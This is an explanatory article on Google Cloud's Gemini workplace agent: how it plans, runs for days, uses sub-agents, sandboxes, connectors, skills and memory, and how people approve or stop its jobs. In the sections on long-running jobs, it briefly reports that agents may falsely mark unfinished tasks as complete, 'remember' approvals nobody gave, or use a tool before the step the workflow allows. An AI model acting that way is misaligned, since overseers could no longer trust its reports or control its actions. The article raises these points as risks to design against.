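# Google's Gemini agent for work: how it operates, what it may access and how far it can be relied on

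## What Google announced and what it built on

The Gemini agent is a software product for office work from Google Cloud, the division of Google that sells computing services to organisations. Google Cloud announced it on 8 October 2026 at the annual Gemini at Work event. A user gives the agent an objective, such as preparing a briefing for a meeting. The agent works towards it on Google's servers, for hours or days if needed, and returns a result.

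Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, presented the product in the keynote. In the published version, *Gemini at Work 2026*, Kurian (2026) called it "a single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, handles knowledge work, creates images and other media, and writes and runs code. It works directly inside Workspace, Google's office software (Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Chat). It also connects to other companies' programs, including Slack and Microsoft 365, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*. People can use it from a web browser, phone, desktop computer or the command line (the text-only interface that technical staff use), as Fernandez noted in *Google lance l’agent Gemini, un agent unique pour tout le travail* (2026).

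Sood (2026) reported in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that Google had launched the agent for enterprise customers in a private preview, a release limited to customers the supplier selects. Google did not say whether it would offer a version for personal accounts. Because access was limited, nearly everything public about the product comes from Google, and Sood added that its reliability on complicated tasks remained to be seen.

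### Models, tokens, tool calls and agents

Any such product is built on a language model, a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The surrounding software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which developers adjust during training, first by having the model predict large amounts of existing text and then by reinforcing the kinds of response they want.

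A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Google's rule of thumb for its own models is that 100 tokens make about 60 to 80 English words. Suppliers measure and charge for the use of models in tokens. Programs send work to Google's models through interfaces called APIs. Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that these were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). If all of that were English prose, it would be about 19 to 26 billion words a minute.

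A model only produces output, so it cannot open a mailbox or change a spreadsheet on its own. A tool call turns that output into action. Developers include in the model's input a list of functions, each with a description and the details it requires. The model can then produce a request in an agreed format, such as `search_mail(sender="Priya", after="2026-10-01")` (an invented example). Ordinary software recognises the request, runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. Because this software accesses the mailbox, with whatever permissions the company has given it, much of the security of these products depends on parts other than the model.

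An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. In outline:

1. The software assembles an input from the objective, the list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces either a tool call or a final result.
3. If it produces a tool call, the software carries out the call, adds the outcome to the record and goes back to the first step.
4. If it produces a final result, the loop ends and the user gets the work.

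Real products add limits on time and spending, and points at which the software must stop and ask a person. The industry has no agreed definition of "agent". Fernandez uses the word to mean a capacity to act as well as to generate a response, and most uses have about that much in common. A chatbot that searches the web before answering already makes tool calls, so it differs from an agent in degree, mainly in how many steps the software takes before a person looks at the work.

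Sood gives the example of someone preparing for an important meeting. Someone using a chatbot searches their emails, finds the right documents in Drive, checks the latest figures in Sheets and perhaps asks for a summary of each. If they ask the agent for a briefing, it searches for the material, checks it and assembles the briefing. Kurian described this way of working as "You give it objectives, not instructions," as Dotson reported in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work* (2026).

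Delegating an objective to an agent can make mistakes harder to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot one question at a time reads each answer before deciding on the next question and can catch mistakes along the way, but after delegating an objective they may see only the end product. If the agent took its sales figures from last quarter's spreadsheet early on, everything after that would rest on the wrong numbers, and the finished briefing could still look perfectly good. An objective such as "Prepare a briefing" also leaves open which figures to use, how long the document should be and whether it may include a confidential email. A detailed instruction would settle those points in advance. Without one, the agent has to infer them from context or stop and ask.

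Dotson quotes Kurian as saying in the keynote that, to deliver finished work, an agent must be connected to a person's workflows, the company's systems of record (the databases it treats as authoritative, such as those for customers or accounts) and the company's controls. The product's usefulness therefore grows with the amount of company data it can reach, since the agent needs to read a person's mail, for example, to write their briefing.

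### One name for several products

Google uses the name "Gemini" for a family of models, a consumer app, a business product and at least three different agents. Its announcement is also inconsistent, using "the Gemini agent" in the title but just "Gemini" for the same thing in the first item of the list below. The table lists the names readers are most likely to see.

| Name | What it is | First appeared |
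|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | Google's language models, for example Gemini 4 Argon | December 2023 |
| Gemini app | Google's chatbot for the general public, previously Bard | February 2024 |
| Gemini Enterprise | Google Cloud's paid AI product for organisations, through which it offers the Gemini agent | October 2025 |
| Gemini Agent (capital A) | An experimental consumer feature of the Gemini app for tasks with several steps | November 2025 |
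| Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Tools for building, running and supervising agents, previously Vertex AI | April 2026 |
| Gemini Spark | A personal agent for tasks across Workspace and the web | May 2026 |
| Gemini agent (small a) | The workplace agent that Google Cloud announced at Gemini at Work | October 2026 |

Confusing the first two rows with the last leads to mistakes about how widely the agent is used and which models it runs on. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, as Rijo reported. That figure counts people using the consumer chatbot, not organisations that have tried the workplace agent. The agent also does not have to run on a Gemini model, since customers can choose Anthropic's Claude models for it, according to Dotson.

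The two consumer agents are easier to mix up with the new product because they do similar things. Google released the earlier one, Gemini Agent, in November 2025 to American subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan. It could carry out multi-step tasks using the web and the subscriber's Gmail and Calendar, and it asked for confirmation before important actions such as purchases. Its name differs from that of the October 2026 product only in the capital A, and some press coverage capitalizes the new agent's name too. Gemini Spark followed in May 2026. Sood fairly cites Spark as a sign that the idea behind the new agent is not entirely new. However, Spark is an individual's assistant, whereas an employer obtains the Gemini agent, connects it to company systems and sets its rules.

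Google announced one Gemini agent, which every employee with access uses under that name. What Google calls coworker agents are persistent agents that have a standing role in a team and their own accounts. According to Dotson, their addresses use the company's own domain, in the pattern @agents.company.com. Some headlines confused the two, including that of *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026), which used the plural and said the agents would get "their own Gmail account".

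Coworker agents also differ from sub-agents, the temporary helpers that the Gemini agent creates for one part of a task. A sub-agent that exists for ten minutes to check a spreadsheet doesn't need an inbox. Sood conflates the two kinds of agent, moving in a single sentence from specialised sub-agents to "these AI coworkers" with identities and email addresses.

### From Agentspace to a single agent

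Google Cloud developed this product in several steps over about two years. In December 2024 it introduced Agentspace, which let employees search and ask questions about documents stored across their company's many separate programs, and let companies add agents that used that search.

Gemini Enterprise replaced Agentspace on 9 October 2025. In its launch post, Google Cloud presented it as a way to bring Google's AI to every employee through a chat interface. Axios' *Google unifies its AI for business efforts with Gemini Enterprise* (2025) reports that a subscription included the latest Gemini models, ready-made agents for work such as research, coding and data science, tools for staff to build more agents with little or no programming, and an "agent finder" for sorting through thousands of agents from Google's partners. Gemini Enterprise already worked inside Microsoft 365 and applications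 from Salesforce and SAP, a year before its reach beyond Google's own programs drew attention in October 2026.

On 22 April 2026, *The new Gemini Enterprise* (Delahunty and Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and described it as the "evolution of Vertex AI", the service on which Google Cloud's customers had built and run AI models since 2021. From then on, Gemini Enterprise consisted of the app that employees open and the platform on which developers build agents and administrators supervise them. At its Cloud Next conference the same month, Google Cloud said that it had built the app on the new platform, so that the platform's monitoring and controls applied to the app too. It also described agents that run for hours or days, a verifiable identity for each agent, and a gateway through which agents' traffic passes.

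Much of what Kurian presented in October had therefore been announced six months earlier. The clearest change is that employees no longer have to choose an agent for each job. The Gemini Enterprise of 2025 was largely a catalogue from which staff picked an agent, unless they built their own. With the Gemini agent, they always turn to the same agent, and the system chooses the helpers, tools and models in the background. This helps employees who may have no idea which of several thousand agents suits their task, but it also takes the choice away from some who could have made it well. It is unclear how well one general agent can replace a purpose-built one, and Google seems to be hedging, since Kurian also announced tools, skills and connectors specific to financial services and legal teams.

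Google supports the launch with adoption figures. In October 2025 Google Cloud said that 65% of its customers used its AI products. A year later, Fernandez reports, the company said that nearly 80% did, and that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue, used Gemini Enterprise. Fernandez points out that these are Google's own numbers and do not independently measure satisfaction or actual deployment. A company with a few dozen licences in one department could count as a user. The figures also predate any wide use of the Gemini agent, so they are evidence about the customers Google can offer it to, but not about how it performs.

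### Availability as of December 2026

Reports from launch day differ in how available they make the agent sound. Sood reported that it was in private preview, which means that not every customer could switch it on. Li (2026), in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*, wrote that it was "available in the Gemini Enterprise app, Workspace, and third-party services", and Dotson wrote that people could reach it anywhere and through any channel. Both describe where the agent works for a customer who has it. On 16 October Fernandez still listed the price and the date of general availability (the stage at which any customer can buy a product on normal terms) as unknown.

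Google executives reportedly told analysts to expect general release around the end of October or early November 2026, but as of 5 December there is no public confirmation that it happened. *Google Cloud lança o Gemini Agent* (Caparroz, 2026), published on 13 November, could be read as news of a general release, because "lança" means "launches". The summary beneath the headline describes an agent that keeps working with the laptop closed and records what it does, but it mentions no change in who can get it.

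Google may have widened access without announcing it, so its silence does not prove a delay. Cloud suppliers sometimes widen access in stages and record the change only in release notes or messages to customers. But a company planning around the agent should treat it as a preview product until Google confirms otherwise. Google Cloud generally supplies preview products as they are, with limited support, and can change them before release. Outsiders can also learn less about the agent during a private preview, because Google chooses which customers get to try it.

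## How the agent turns an objective into finished work

Launch reports only outline how the Gemini agent works. According to Europa Press' *Google Cloud lanza el Agente Gemini unificado* (2026), Kurian said that it plans the work, uses skills and tools, connects to a company's systems and delivers a finished result. In April and May 2026, Google staff published far more detail about long-running agents in general, mostly for developers building their own. Google built the Gemini Enterprise app on the same platform, so the Gemini agent probably works in much the same way, though this is an inference from the older material.

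### One job from start to finish

Sood's example of a meeting briefing can show the stages. Suppose that on Tuesday a sales manager asks for a two-page briefing for Thursday's contract renewal meeting with Norwood, an invented customer. The correspondence is in Gmail, the contract is in Drive and the sales figures are in Sheets. The job might run like this:

| Stage | What happens in the briefing job | Described by Google or inferred? |
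|---|---|---|
| Objective | The manager types the request and attaches an old briefing as a model for the layout. | Google has said that a request can include files and folders. |
| Plan | The agent lists what it needs: recent emails, the contract, any complaints and this year's sales. | Google has said that the agent plans. The form of the plan is inferred. |
| Tool calls | The agent searches Gmail, opens the contract and reads the spreadsheet. | Google has described this. |
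| Check | The agent finds that the spreadsheet stops in August. | Inferred |
| Revised plan | The agent looks for a newer spreadsheet and, if there isn't one, asks a colleague in finance. | Inferred |
| Delivery | The agent writes the briefing in Docs and tells the manager that it is ready. | Google has said that the agent delivers work inside documents and email. The notification is inferred. |

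An agent can plan within the same loop it uses for the rest of the job. The model writes a list of things to find, the software adds the list to the record of the job, and the model receives it again on each later run. If a tool call turns up something unexpected, the model can write a new version of the plan. Some agents use a separate model or program for planning, and the launch reports don't make clear whether Gemini's agent does.

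Ordinary software can do some of the checking. A short script can confirm that the monthly sales add up to the yearly total, or that every file opened correctly. But if Drive holds both a sales forecast and the actual sales, and the agent picks the forecast by mistake, the script won't detect the error because the forecast's months add up too. Catching it requires judging what the spreadsheet is for, and a model that reviews its own choice of file may well misread the file the same way again.

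The agent can also stop too early. In the basic loop, the job ends when the model produces a final result, whether or not the work is complete. *Long-running Agents*, by Google Cloud director Osmani, describes models that mark unfinished tasks as complete. It lists verification, along with persistence and recovery, among the problems that developers of long-running agents have to solve.

The manager has some means of catching such mistakes. *Google привносить агентний ШІ в Gemini* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the launch, describes a "task folder" where users can follow a job. The folder shows the model's reasoning, the tasks it has delegated to sub-agents, the skills it has loaded, its code and its progress. If the folder also lists the files the agent opened, the manager could spot the forecast in a few seconds. That list would be better evidence than the displayed reasoning, because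 the software records which files it opened, whereas the model writes the reasoning and can get it wrong.

### Working for days with the laptop closed

The manager can close the laptop because the job runs on Google's servers, which also store the results. For the same reason, someone can start a task on a laptop and continue on a phone without explaining it again, as Sood reports. Dotson lists files on people's desktops among the things the agent can use, but these are probably an exception, because a program in the cloud can't read a file that exists only on a closed laptop. The agent would need a copy beforehand or would have to wait until the laptop was open again.

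Many office jobs involve a lot of waiting. In the briefing, the agent emails Priya in finance on Tuesday evening to ask for the September figures, and Priya replies on Wednesday afternoon. The agent has nothing useful to do in between, but it must keep track of what it is waiting for.

Google's fullest explanation of how to build a long-running agent is Saboo and Dong's (2026) tutorial, *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*. Its example agent onboards a new employee over about two weeks. It sends a welcome packet, waits for signed documents, has a sub-agent set up accounts, waits for a laptop to arrive and sends a schedule for the first day.

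The simplest design keeps every message and tool result in one long history and gives the model all of it on every run. Saboo and Dong give three reasons why this breaks down over days or weeks. First, the history fills with old material, and the model loses track of which step it is on. Second, after a long pause, the model may "remember" approvals that nobody gave. Third, the cost grows quickly. If each turn adds *k* tokens, the model reads *k* tokens on the first run, 2*k* on the second and so on, for a total of *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 over *n* turns. With 200 tokens a turn and 1,000 turns, the final history is only 200,000 tokens long, but the model has read about 100 million tokens, though repeated text may be billed at a discount.

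Their solution is to store the position of the job separately, in a database. Engineers call this durable state, because it survives when the program stops. The tutorial's agent has six possible positions, from `START` through `WELCOME_SENT` and `DOCUMENTS_SIGNED` to `COMPLETED`. The database also holds the new employee's details and a list of events that the agent is waiting for. On each run, the software puts these items into the model's instructions, so the model doesn't have to work them out from old messages. The equivalent for the briefing might look like this:

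```
current_step:    WAITING_FOR_FIGURES
job_details:     Norwood renewal, meeting Thursday, two pages
pending_signals: reply from Priya
```

In the tutorial, a pause then works as follows:

1. A tool sends the welcome packet and records in the database that the agent is waiting for a signature.
2. The program can shut down completely, so the wait uses no computing power.
3. When the employee signs, the signing service sends a message to a web address set aside for that purpose (a webhook).
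4. The message starts the program again, which loads the saved state and changes the current step to `DOCUMENTS_SIGNED`.
5. Only then does the model run, with instructions that already contain the new step.

For the briefing, the arrival of Priya's email would take the place of the signature. It is unclear whether the Gemini agent responds to a new email at once or checks for replies periodically.

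Saboo and Dong write that their agent cannot skip a step because the list of positions enforces the order, but their code gives a weaker guarantee. The order appears in the model's written instructions, and the tool that sends the welcome packet doesn't check the current step before it runs. A model that didn't follow its instructions could therefore use a tool too early. The tutorial includes a test in which a user asks the agent to create the accounts before the employee has signed, and the agent passes only if it calls no tools. The test is useful, but one conversation can't show that the model will refuse every time.

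In a guest article for Turing Post, a newsletter that Google Cloud supports, Osmani and Saboo recommend the stricter approach of defining workflows as graphs, so that the software determines which step can follow which. They prefer this to putting the order in a prompt that a model "might decide to shortcut". Google Cloud announced a graph-based framework for its developer kit in April 2026. Graphs suit work such as onboarding, where the company knows the steps in advance. A briefing is harder to handle this way because the agent plans as it goes, and the Gemini agent's main attraction is that it accepts objectives of that kind.

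### Failures and stale information

Servers also fail in the middle of jobs. Osmani and Saboo describe an agent that processes 200 documents in four hours and hits an error on the next one. Without a saved checkpoint, it would have to start again. Their sample program saves its progress after every 50 documents, so an error on document 201 loses almost no work, while an error on document 249 means processing 48 documents again. Saving more often would reduce the repeated work but slow the job down.

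If the server fails after the agent has emailed Priya but before it has saved that fact, the resumed agent may email her again. A second email might do harm, unlike a second reading of a document. Osmani and Saboo briefly mention the standard remedy, idempotency, which means designing an operation so that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the software could give each outgoing email a unique number and block any email whose number has already been used. This is much harder to arrange when the action takes place in another company's program that has no such check.

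A saved state can also be out of date. Osmani and Saboo describe an agent that pauses for approval at hour 8, receives it at hour 32 and picks up "exactly where it left off". They criticise conventional systems for resuming in the hope that nothing has changed, but preserving the agent's state perfectly doesn't solve that problem. By Wednesday afternoon someone may have corrected the August figures or moved the meeting to Friday. The agent would have to recheck the calendar and the spreadsheet before finishing, and a developer or the model has to include that step in the plan.

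Google's material gives different figures for how long agents can run or keep their state. *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force* (Gholami, April 2026) describes agents that work for hours or days. Osmani and Saboo write that Agent Runtime, Google's service for running agents, can keep an agent's state for up to seven days. Saboo and Dong write that their agent, deployed on the same service, runs reliably for weeks, perhaps because they keep its state in a separate database. None of these figures is a stated limit for the Gemini agent.

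### Dividing the work among sub-agents

A sub-agent, a temporary helper for one part of a task, can be a second copy of the same loop with its own instructions, tools and record. The main agent, or coordinator, starts it much as it calls a tool, and gets a result back.

The tutorial by Saboo and Dong contains a simple example of delegation. Once a new employee has signed the documents, the coordinator hands over to a sub-agent that sets up email and Slack accounts. The sub-agent has one tool and receives a short instruction, the current step and the employee's details. After creating the accounts, it updates the shared state and returns control to the coordinator. Saboo and Dong divide the work this way because, they say, a model works less well with every tool and instruction in a single prompt. A developer wrote this sub-agent in advance, but an agent that creates sub-agents as it needs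 them must also write their instructions, and a vague instruction can undermine the work from the start.

For the briefing, the coordinator might create three sub-agents: one to read the emails, one to read the contract and one to work out Norwood's spending. None depends on the others' results, so they can run in parallel, but the writing has to come afterwards. If the three tasks take six, four and nine minutes and the writing takes five, the whole job takes 24 minutes in sequence but 14 in parallel, because the coordinator waits only for the slowest task. Working in parallel doesn't reduce the number of tokens used, and may increase it if each sub-agent has to read the same background.

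It is hard to decide how much context each sub-agent should receive. Dotson reports that the Gemini agent maintains one set of memories and context with all its sub-agents, but not how much of it goes into each one's input. Suppose the emails mention that Norwood buys some products through a subsidiary with another name. If the spreadsheet sub-agent isn't given this information, it will add the figures correctly but report only part of the spending. Giving every sub-agent all the emails would avoid that mistake but bring back the overloaded prompts that sub-agents are meant to prevent.

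The coordinator then has to merge the results. In Osmani and Saboo's account, it keeps the overall state of the job and manages the handoffs. Results can conflict. For example, an email might promise Norwood a 10% discount while the draft contract sets it at 5%. A good briefing would point this out to the manager, but a coordinator that receives only two short summaries could easily pick one figure, or miss the conflict because one summary left out the discount.

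If each of four parts of a job has a 95% chance of being right, and errors in the parts are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. (The 95% is an illustration, not a measurement of Google's agent.) In practice the errors often aren't independent. If the coordinator starts with the wrong Norwood, all three searches go wrong together, and their results may agree convincingly. Mistakes also become harder to see as one agent passes results to another. The spreadsheet sub-agent may return "€410,000" without mentioning that the number is a forecast, and nothing in the coordinator's input would then reveal it.

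Developers can test and replace each specialist separately, which helps to contain a bad software update. But a faulty specialist still passes its output to whatever uses it next, so "never" is too strong when Osmani and Saboo write of such updates that "a bad deployment in one specialist never cascades to the others". A sensible precaution is to make each sub-agent return the file name and cell for every figure, so that the coordinator or the manager can look it up.

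### Where the code runs

For the briefing, the agent may write and run a short program, perhaps to add up Norwood's orders and draw a chart. A model can write faulty code, and an attacker might trick it into writing harmful code, so suppliers run such programs in a sandbox. This is an environment cut off from other systems, with only the files and network access that its operator allows. If the program deletes every file it can find, it should destroy only the temporary copies in the sandbox.

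Gholami wrote in April that Gemini Enterprise's long-running agents operate inside "secure cloud sandboxes", and Europa Press reports that the new product also runs agents in an isolated environment. The agents' traffic passes through Agent Gateway, where Google's software enforces a company's policies. In their launch reports, Europa Press, Sood and Сизов don't specify which websites code in the sandbox can contact, how long its files last or whether sub-agents share one sandbox.

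A sandbox protects against only some mistakes. If the agent has permission to send email from the manager's account, it can send Norwood the internal briefing through the ordinary Gmail tool without any code escaping the sandbox. A program can also run safely in the sandbox and still produce the wrong total because it adds up the wrong column.

### Where people can use it

According to Сизов, people can open the agent in a browser, on a phone or computer, or from the command line, and can also use it inside Workspace, Microsoft 365, Slack and ServiceNow, a program many companies use for internal requests. Dotson adds that it needs no dedicated interface. The manager could therefore ask for the briefing in Slack, check its progress on a phone and read the result in Docs, while the job stays on Google's servers.

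According to Kurian, the agent has the same memory, skills and controls inside Workspace as elsewhere. Europa Press reports that it also suggests tasks there and highlights messages in the inbox, so the agent might itself propose preparing a briefing after Norwood's invitation arrives. It is unclear whether users can oversee the agent equally well everywhere it is available. The task folder would be awkward to reproduce on a command line or in a Slack conversation, and a manager who sees the agent only in those places might miss the details that would reveal a mistake.

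### Approving and stopping a job

In the April version of Gemini Enterprise, according to Gholami, staff who built an agent in Agent Designer could inspect, test and approve each step of the workflow before it ran. They could also add checkpoints where the agent had to wait for a person to review an action or give advice. For jobs under way, an Inbox sorted notifications into groups such as "Needs your input", "Errors" and "Completed".

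A test version of a new interface also leaked that month. Android Authority's *Gemini could soon act more like a coworker than a chatbot* (2026) reported that it had panels for the goal, the agents, the connected apps and the files, and a switch labelled "Require a human review". The switch suggested that the system would wait for approval before doing anything sensitive. The interface resembles what Google announced in October, but companies often change or drop features before release, so the leak is weak evidence about the finished product.

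When the agent asks for approval matters more than how often it asks. Most of the briefing job is reading and drafting, which the manager can correct later. The exceptions are emailing Priya and sending the finished briefing to anyone else. Asking for approval before each of these would interrupt the manager twice. If the agent asked permission to open every file, the manager would probably start approving requests without reading them, including the two that mattered.

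Stopping a job can also be a problem, particularly when nobody is watching it. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers the consumer Gemini Agent, warns that users may be unable to stop an unintended task if a scheduled action runs while they are offline. It advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks. The workplace agent is a different product and may have better controls, but it is also meant to work while people are away, and Google is offering it for work that many companies would consider important.

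In their launch reports, Sood, Europa Press and Сизов don't say which actions need approval by default, or what the agent does if the approver is away. They also don't say whether a stop command reaches sub-agents immediately, or whether a sub-agent that is halfway through updating a spreadsheet finishes first or leaves it half changed. A company in the private preview could safely test the stop command by starting a job that uses several sub-agents on copies of real files, stopping it from a phone and checking what each sub-agent had changed.

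## What the agent knows: connectors, skills and memory

The Norwood briefing needs facts that no model learned in training, such as who complained in August, what the contract says and how the sales manager likes a briefing laid out. Three parts of the product supply them. Connectors fetch records from other programs, skills provide instructions for one kind of task, and memory keeps information from earlier work. The software adds all of this to the model's input as text.

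Google has documented connectors, skills and memory mainly for the Gemini Enterprise app, and some of the app's published limits don't match what Google announced for the Gemini agent in October.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

For the agent to get Norwood's record from Salesforce, a program companies use to track customers and sales, someone has to write software that translates between the two. If each supplier of agents wrote a separate translator for every program, 10 agents and 50 programs would need 500 translators. With a common standard, each agent and each program needs only one, for a total of 60. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard of this kind. In a tutorial on connecting agents to Workspace, Google describes it as a "plug-and-play" interface between AI applications and data sources or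 tools.

A program takes part through an MCP server, which accepts requests in the standard format. An exchange runs like this:

1. The agent's software asks the server what tools it offers.
2. The server returns the list in the standard format.
3. The software adds the list to the model's input, and the model produces a tool call.
4. The software sends the call to the server with an access token, a string of characters that shows whose permissions apply.
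5. The server checks the token, reads or changes the record and returns the result.

A request to change Norwood's record might look like this (the tool is invented):

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_deal",
    "arguments": {"customer": "Norwood", "stage": "Renewal agreed"}
  }
}
```

A request to read the record has the same form but names a different tool, and the server returns the record instead of a confirmation. A server can label a tool as read-only, but the agent's software determines how that label is used, so whether a person gets to approve a change depends on the agent's design. In Google's tutorial, one agent waits for the user to click a tick before it sends an email, while another sends a Chat message as soon as the model calls the tool.

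The second agent's instructions also require the model to search company data "even if you believe you already know the answer". Without such an instruction, a model may answer from its training or from something earlier in the conversation. The instruction makes this less frequent but does not prevent it.

### Which systems the agent can reach

Dotson lists the agent's main connections, which include Workspace, Microsoft Office, Teams, Slack and Confluence for documents and messages. The agent also connects to Jira, which tracks project tasks, to Salesforce and ServiceNow, and to databases such as BigQuery, Snowflake, Databricks and Postgres.

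Google is adding connectors quickly. According to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, a single connector for Microsoft 365 became generally available on 19 November 2026. It covers SharePoint, OneDrive, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and it can search, send mail and schedule meetings. Administrators choose which of these actions to allow. More than 80 other connectors followed the next day, including ones for the payment service Stripe and the hotel search site Trivago. Mitchell (2026) reported in April, in *Google expands Gemini Enterprise with governance features*, that companies can also connect their own programs through MCP.

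How fresh the data is depends on how a connector retrieves it, not on how many connectors are available. Traditionally, Gemini Enterprise has copied data from the connected program into a "data store" and searched the copy. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise release notes* describe an alternative for databases, in preview since 2 October 2026, which leaves the data in place and queries it with each user's own credentials. If finance corrects the August figures at noon and the next copy runs at midnight, a briefing written from the copy at 3 p.m. will contain the old figures. Querying the database directly would return the corrected ones, if the database is available and the model writes the query correctly.

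### Workspace Intelligence

Working out which of 400 emails about Norwood matter is harder than getting access to Gmail. Google announced Workspace Intelligence in April 2026 to address this problem. *Google's company memory is personal* (Reynar, 2026) quotes Google as saying that it turns scattered emails, chats and files into "a cohesive knowledge graph". A knowledge graph stores things and the relations between them, for example that Priya works in finance and wrote a spreadsheet about Norwood. The software can follow those links to find the spreadsheet even if its title doesn't mention Norwood.

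Workspace Intelligence draws on Gmail, Chat, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides, and on outside programs including Salesforce, Asana and Jira. It also learns how each employee styles and formats their work, according to TechRadar's *Google Workspace gets a new intelligence layer* (2026). Android Authority's *Google turns Gemini into an all-knowing digital coworker with Workspace Intelligence* (2026) calls the result "institutional memory", an understanding of a company's history and projects. That description is generous, because a graph of who wrote what about which project improves search but doesn't establish which of two contradictory emails was right.

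### What a skill contains

A skill is a small folder of instructions. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, the only file it must contain is `SKILL.md`, which has a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also hold scripts for operations that should run the same way every time, reference documents, and templates for the finished work. A skill for the sales manager's briefings might read:

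```
---
name: renewal-briefing
description: Writes a two-page briefing for a contract
  renewal meeting. Use when asked to prepare for a renewal.
---
1. Note the contract's end date and current discount.
2. Use actual sales, never forecasts. Give the file and
   cell for every figure.
3. Check whether the customer also buys through subsidiaries.
4. Put unresolved complaints first.
```

The second and third instructions address two mistakes described earlier, when the agent took a forecast for actual sales and missed a subsidiary. An experienced employee could write these instructions once for the whole sales team. They make the mistakes less likely but don't rule them out, because the model may misapply an instruction, and a file called "Sales 2026" may contain no sign that it is a forecast.

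Employees can create a skill by filling in a form, describing it in a chat or uploading a finished folder. Dotson reports that they can also ask an agent to turn a task into a reusable template, which would save them from writing down a procedure they have just carried out. However, Google Cloud states that creating a skill by chat in the Gemini Enterprise app doesn't use the conversation or the connectors as input, so the employee has to describe the procedure again. Google Cloud also lists skills as unavailable "for use with agents". This presumably refers to the separate agents that employees build or choose, since Google announced the Gemini agent with skills.

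Turning one finished task into a general procedure is hard. Norwood's briefing was two pages long because the manager asked for two pages, and the agent emailed Priya because the sales spreadsheet had no data after August. A template made from that job could wrongly require a two-page briefing and an email to Priya every time. The person who publishes it would need to try it on a few other customers first.

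### Why the agent loads only the relevant skill

Tessl's *skill creator*, a set of instructions for writing skills for Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, describes three levels of loading. In this kind of design, the model always has each skill's name and description. It receives the full instructions only when a skill seems relevant, and reference documents only when the task requires them.

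Suppose a company has 60 skills, each with a description of 100 tokens and instructions of 5,000. Loading everything would add 60 × 5,100 = 306,000 tokens to every run of the model. Loading the 60 descriptions and one set of instructions would add 6,000 + 5,000 = 11,000, about 4% as much. Over a job with 40 runs, this would save nearly 12 million input tokens. It would also keep 59 irrelevant sets of instructions out of the model's input. Scripts can save more, because the software can run a script and give the model only the output.

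The saving depends on the model choosing the right skill from descriptions of at most 1,024 characters each. If one skill covers "customer briefings" and another "renewal briefings", the model may load the wrong one, and the employee may not notice. In the Gemini Enterprise app, employees can avoid this by naming the skill in their request, if they know it exists.

### Sharing skills across a company

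Gemini comes with a library of Google's own skills, and employees can publish theirs to a shared company registry, according to Dotson. For developers, Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview* describes a private store that agents can search for skills while they work. Each revision of a skill is a fixed snapshot, so if the sales team changes its briefing skill in October, someone investigating a bad September briefing can still look up the September wording.

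The registry checks each skill automatically. The published checks cover the skill's packaging and reject a folder that is too large, has duplicate file names or lacks a description. They don't assess the skill's instructions, so a skill that told the agent to use forecasts would pass them.

People have to check that a skill's content is correct. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* says that the skills feature is off by default in the Gemini Enterprise app. An administrator who turns on sharing can review each request or let employees share freely, and can later suspend, disable or delete a skill. Review makes most sense for skills that many people will use. An IT administrator can't easily tell whether a procedure for contract renewals is correct, so someone in sales would be better placed to check it. Releasebot reported in November that owners can also restore an earlier version of a skill.

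### The data, finance and legal versions

Google's specialised offerings each combine connectors and skills for one profession. Kurian announced skills for data analysis that let business users ask questions in plain language, along with versions for financial services and legal teams. The finance version has more than 50 skills and draws on data from FactSet and LSEG, two large suppliers of market information. The legal version connects to NetDocuments and iManage, where many law firms store their documents. Connectors for FactSet, iManage and NetDocuments were among those that became generally available on 20 November.

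In data analysis, the hard part is often deciding what a term means. If Norwood has received invoices for €410,000 this year and paid €380,000 of them, either figure could answer the question "What is our revenue from Norwood?" Futurum Group's *Gemini Enterprise Governing and Scaling the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) argues that the system fails if an agent and the finance director define revenue differently. It favours a semantic layer, a central set of definitions that every query uses. Google sells one as part of Looker, its data analysis product.

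Futurum Group overstates the case when it says the combination "ensures" that agents use governed, universal metrics. A semantic layer fixes the formula for revenue once someone has agreed on it, but the agent still has to choose the right measure. A manager who asks how much Norwood "brings in" might mean revenue, profit or cash. The number of skills in the finance and legal versions is weak evidence of quality. A bank would learn more by running one of them on last quarter's work, where it already knows the correct result.

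### Four kinds of memory

Connectors and skills mostly hold what a company has written down for everyone. Memory holds what the agent has picked up from working with someone. Kurian names four kinds:

| Kind | What it holds | Example from the sales manager's work |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The current conversation or job | The manager writes "make it shorter", and "it" means the Norwood briefing. |
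| Semantic | Facts | Norwood's contract ends on 31 March. |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things | The manager wants complaints on the first page. |
| Episodic | Past events | In June the agent left out a subsidiary, and the manager corrected the total. |

Session memory is the simplest kind. Google's *Building Stateful and Personalized Agents with ADK*, a tutorial for developers, illustrates it with a shopper who writes "I want to buy it" after discussing a shoe. If the software starts a new session for every message, the model has no record of what "it" refers to.

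The last three terms come from psychology, and in software they overlap. A correction from June is an event, but its lesson, to check for subsidiaries, is a procedure. Procedural memory also overlaps with skills, but a skill is a document that someone can read and approve, while the agent may acquire a habit without anyone deciding that it should.

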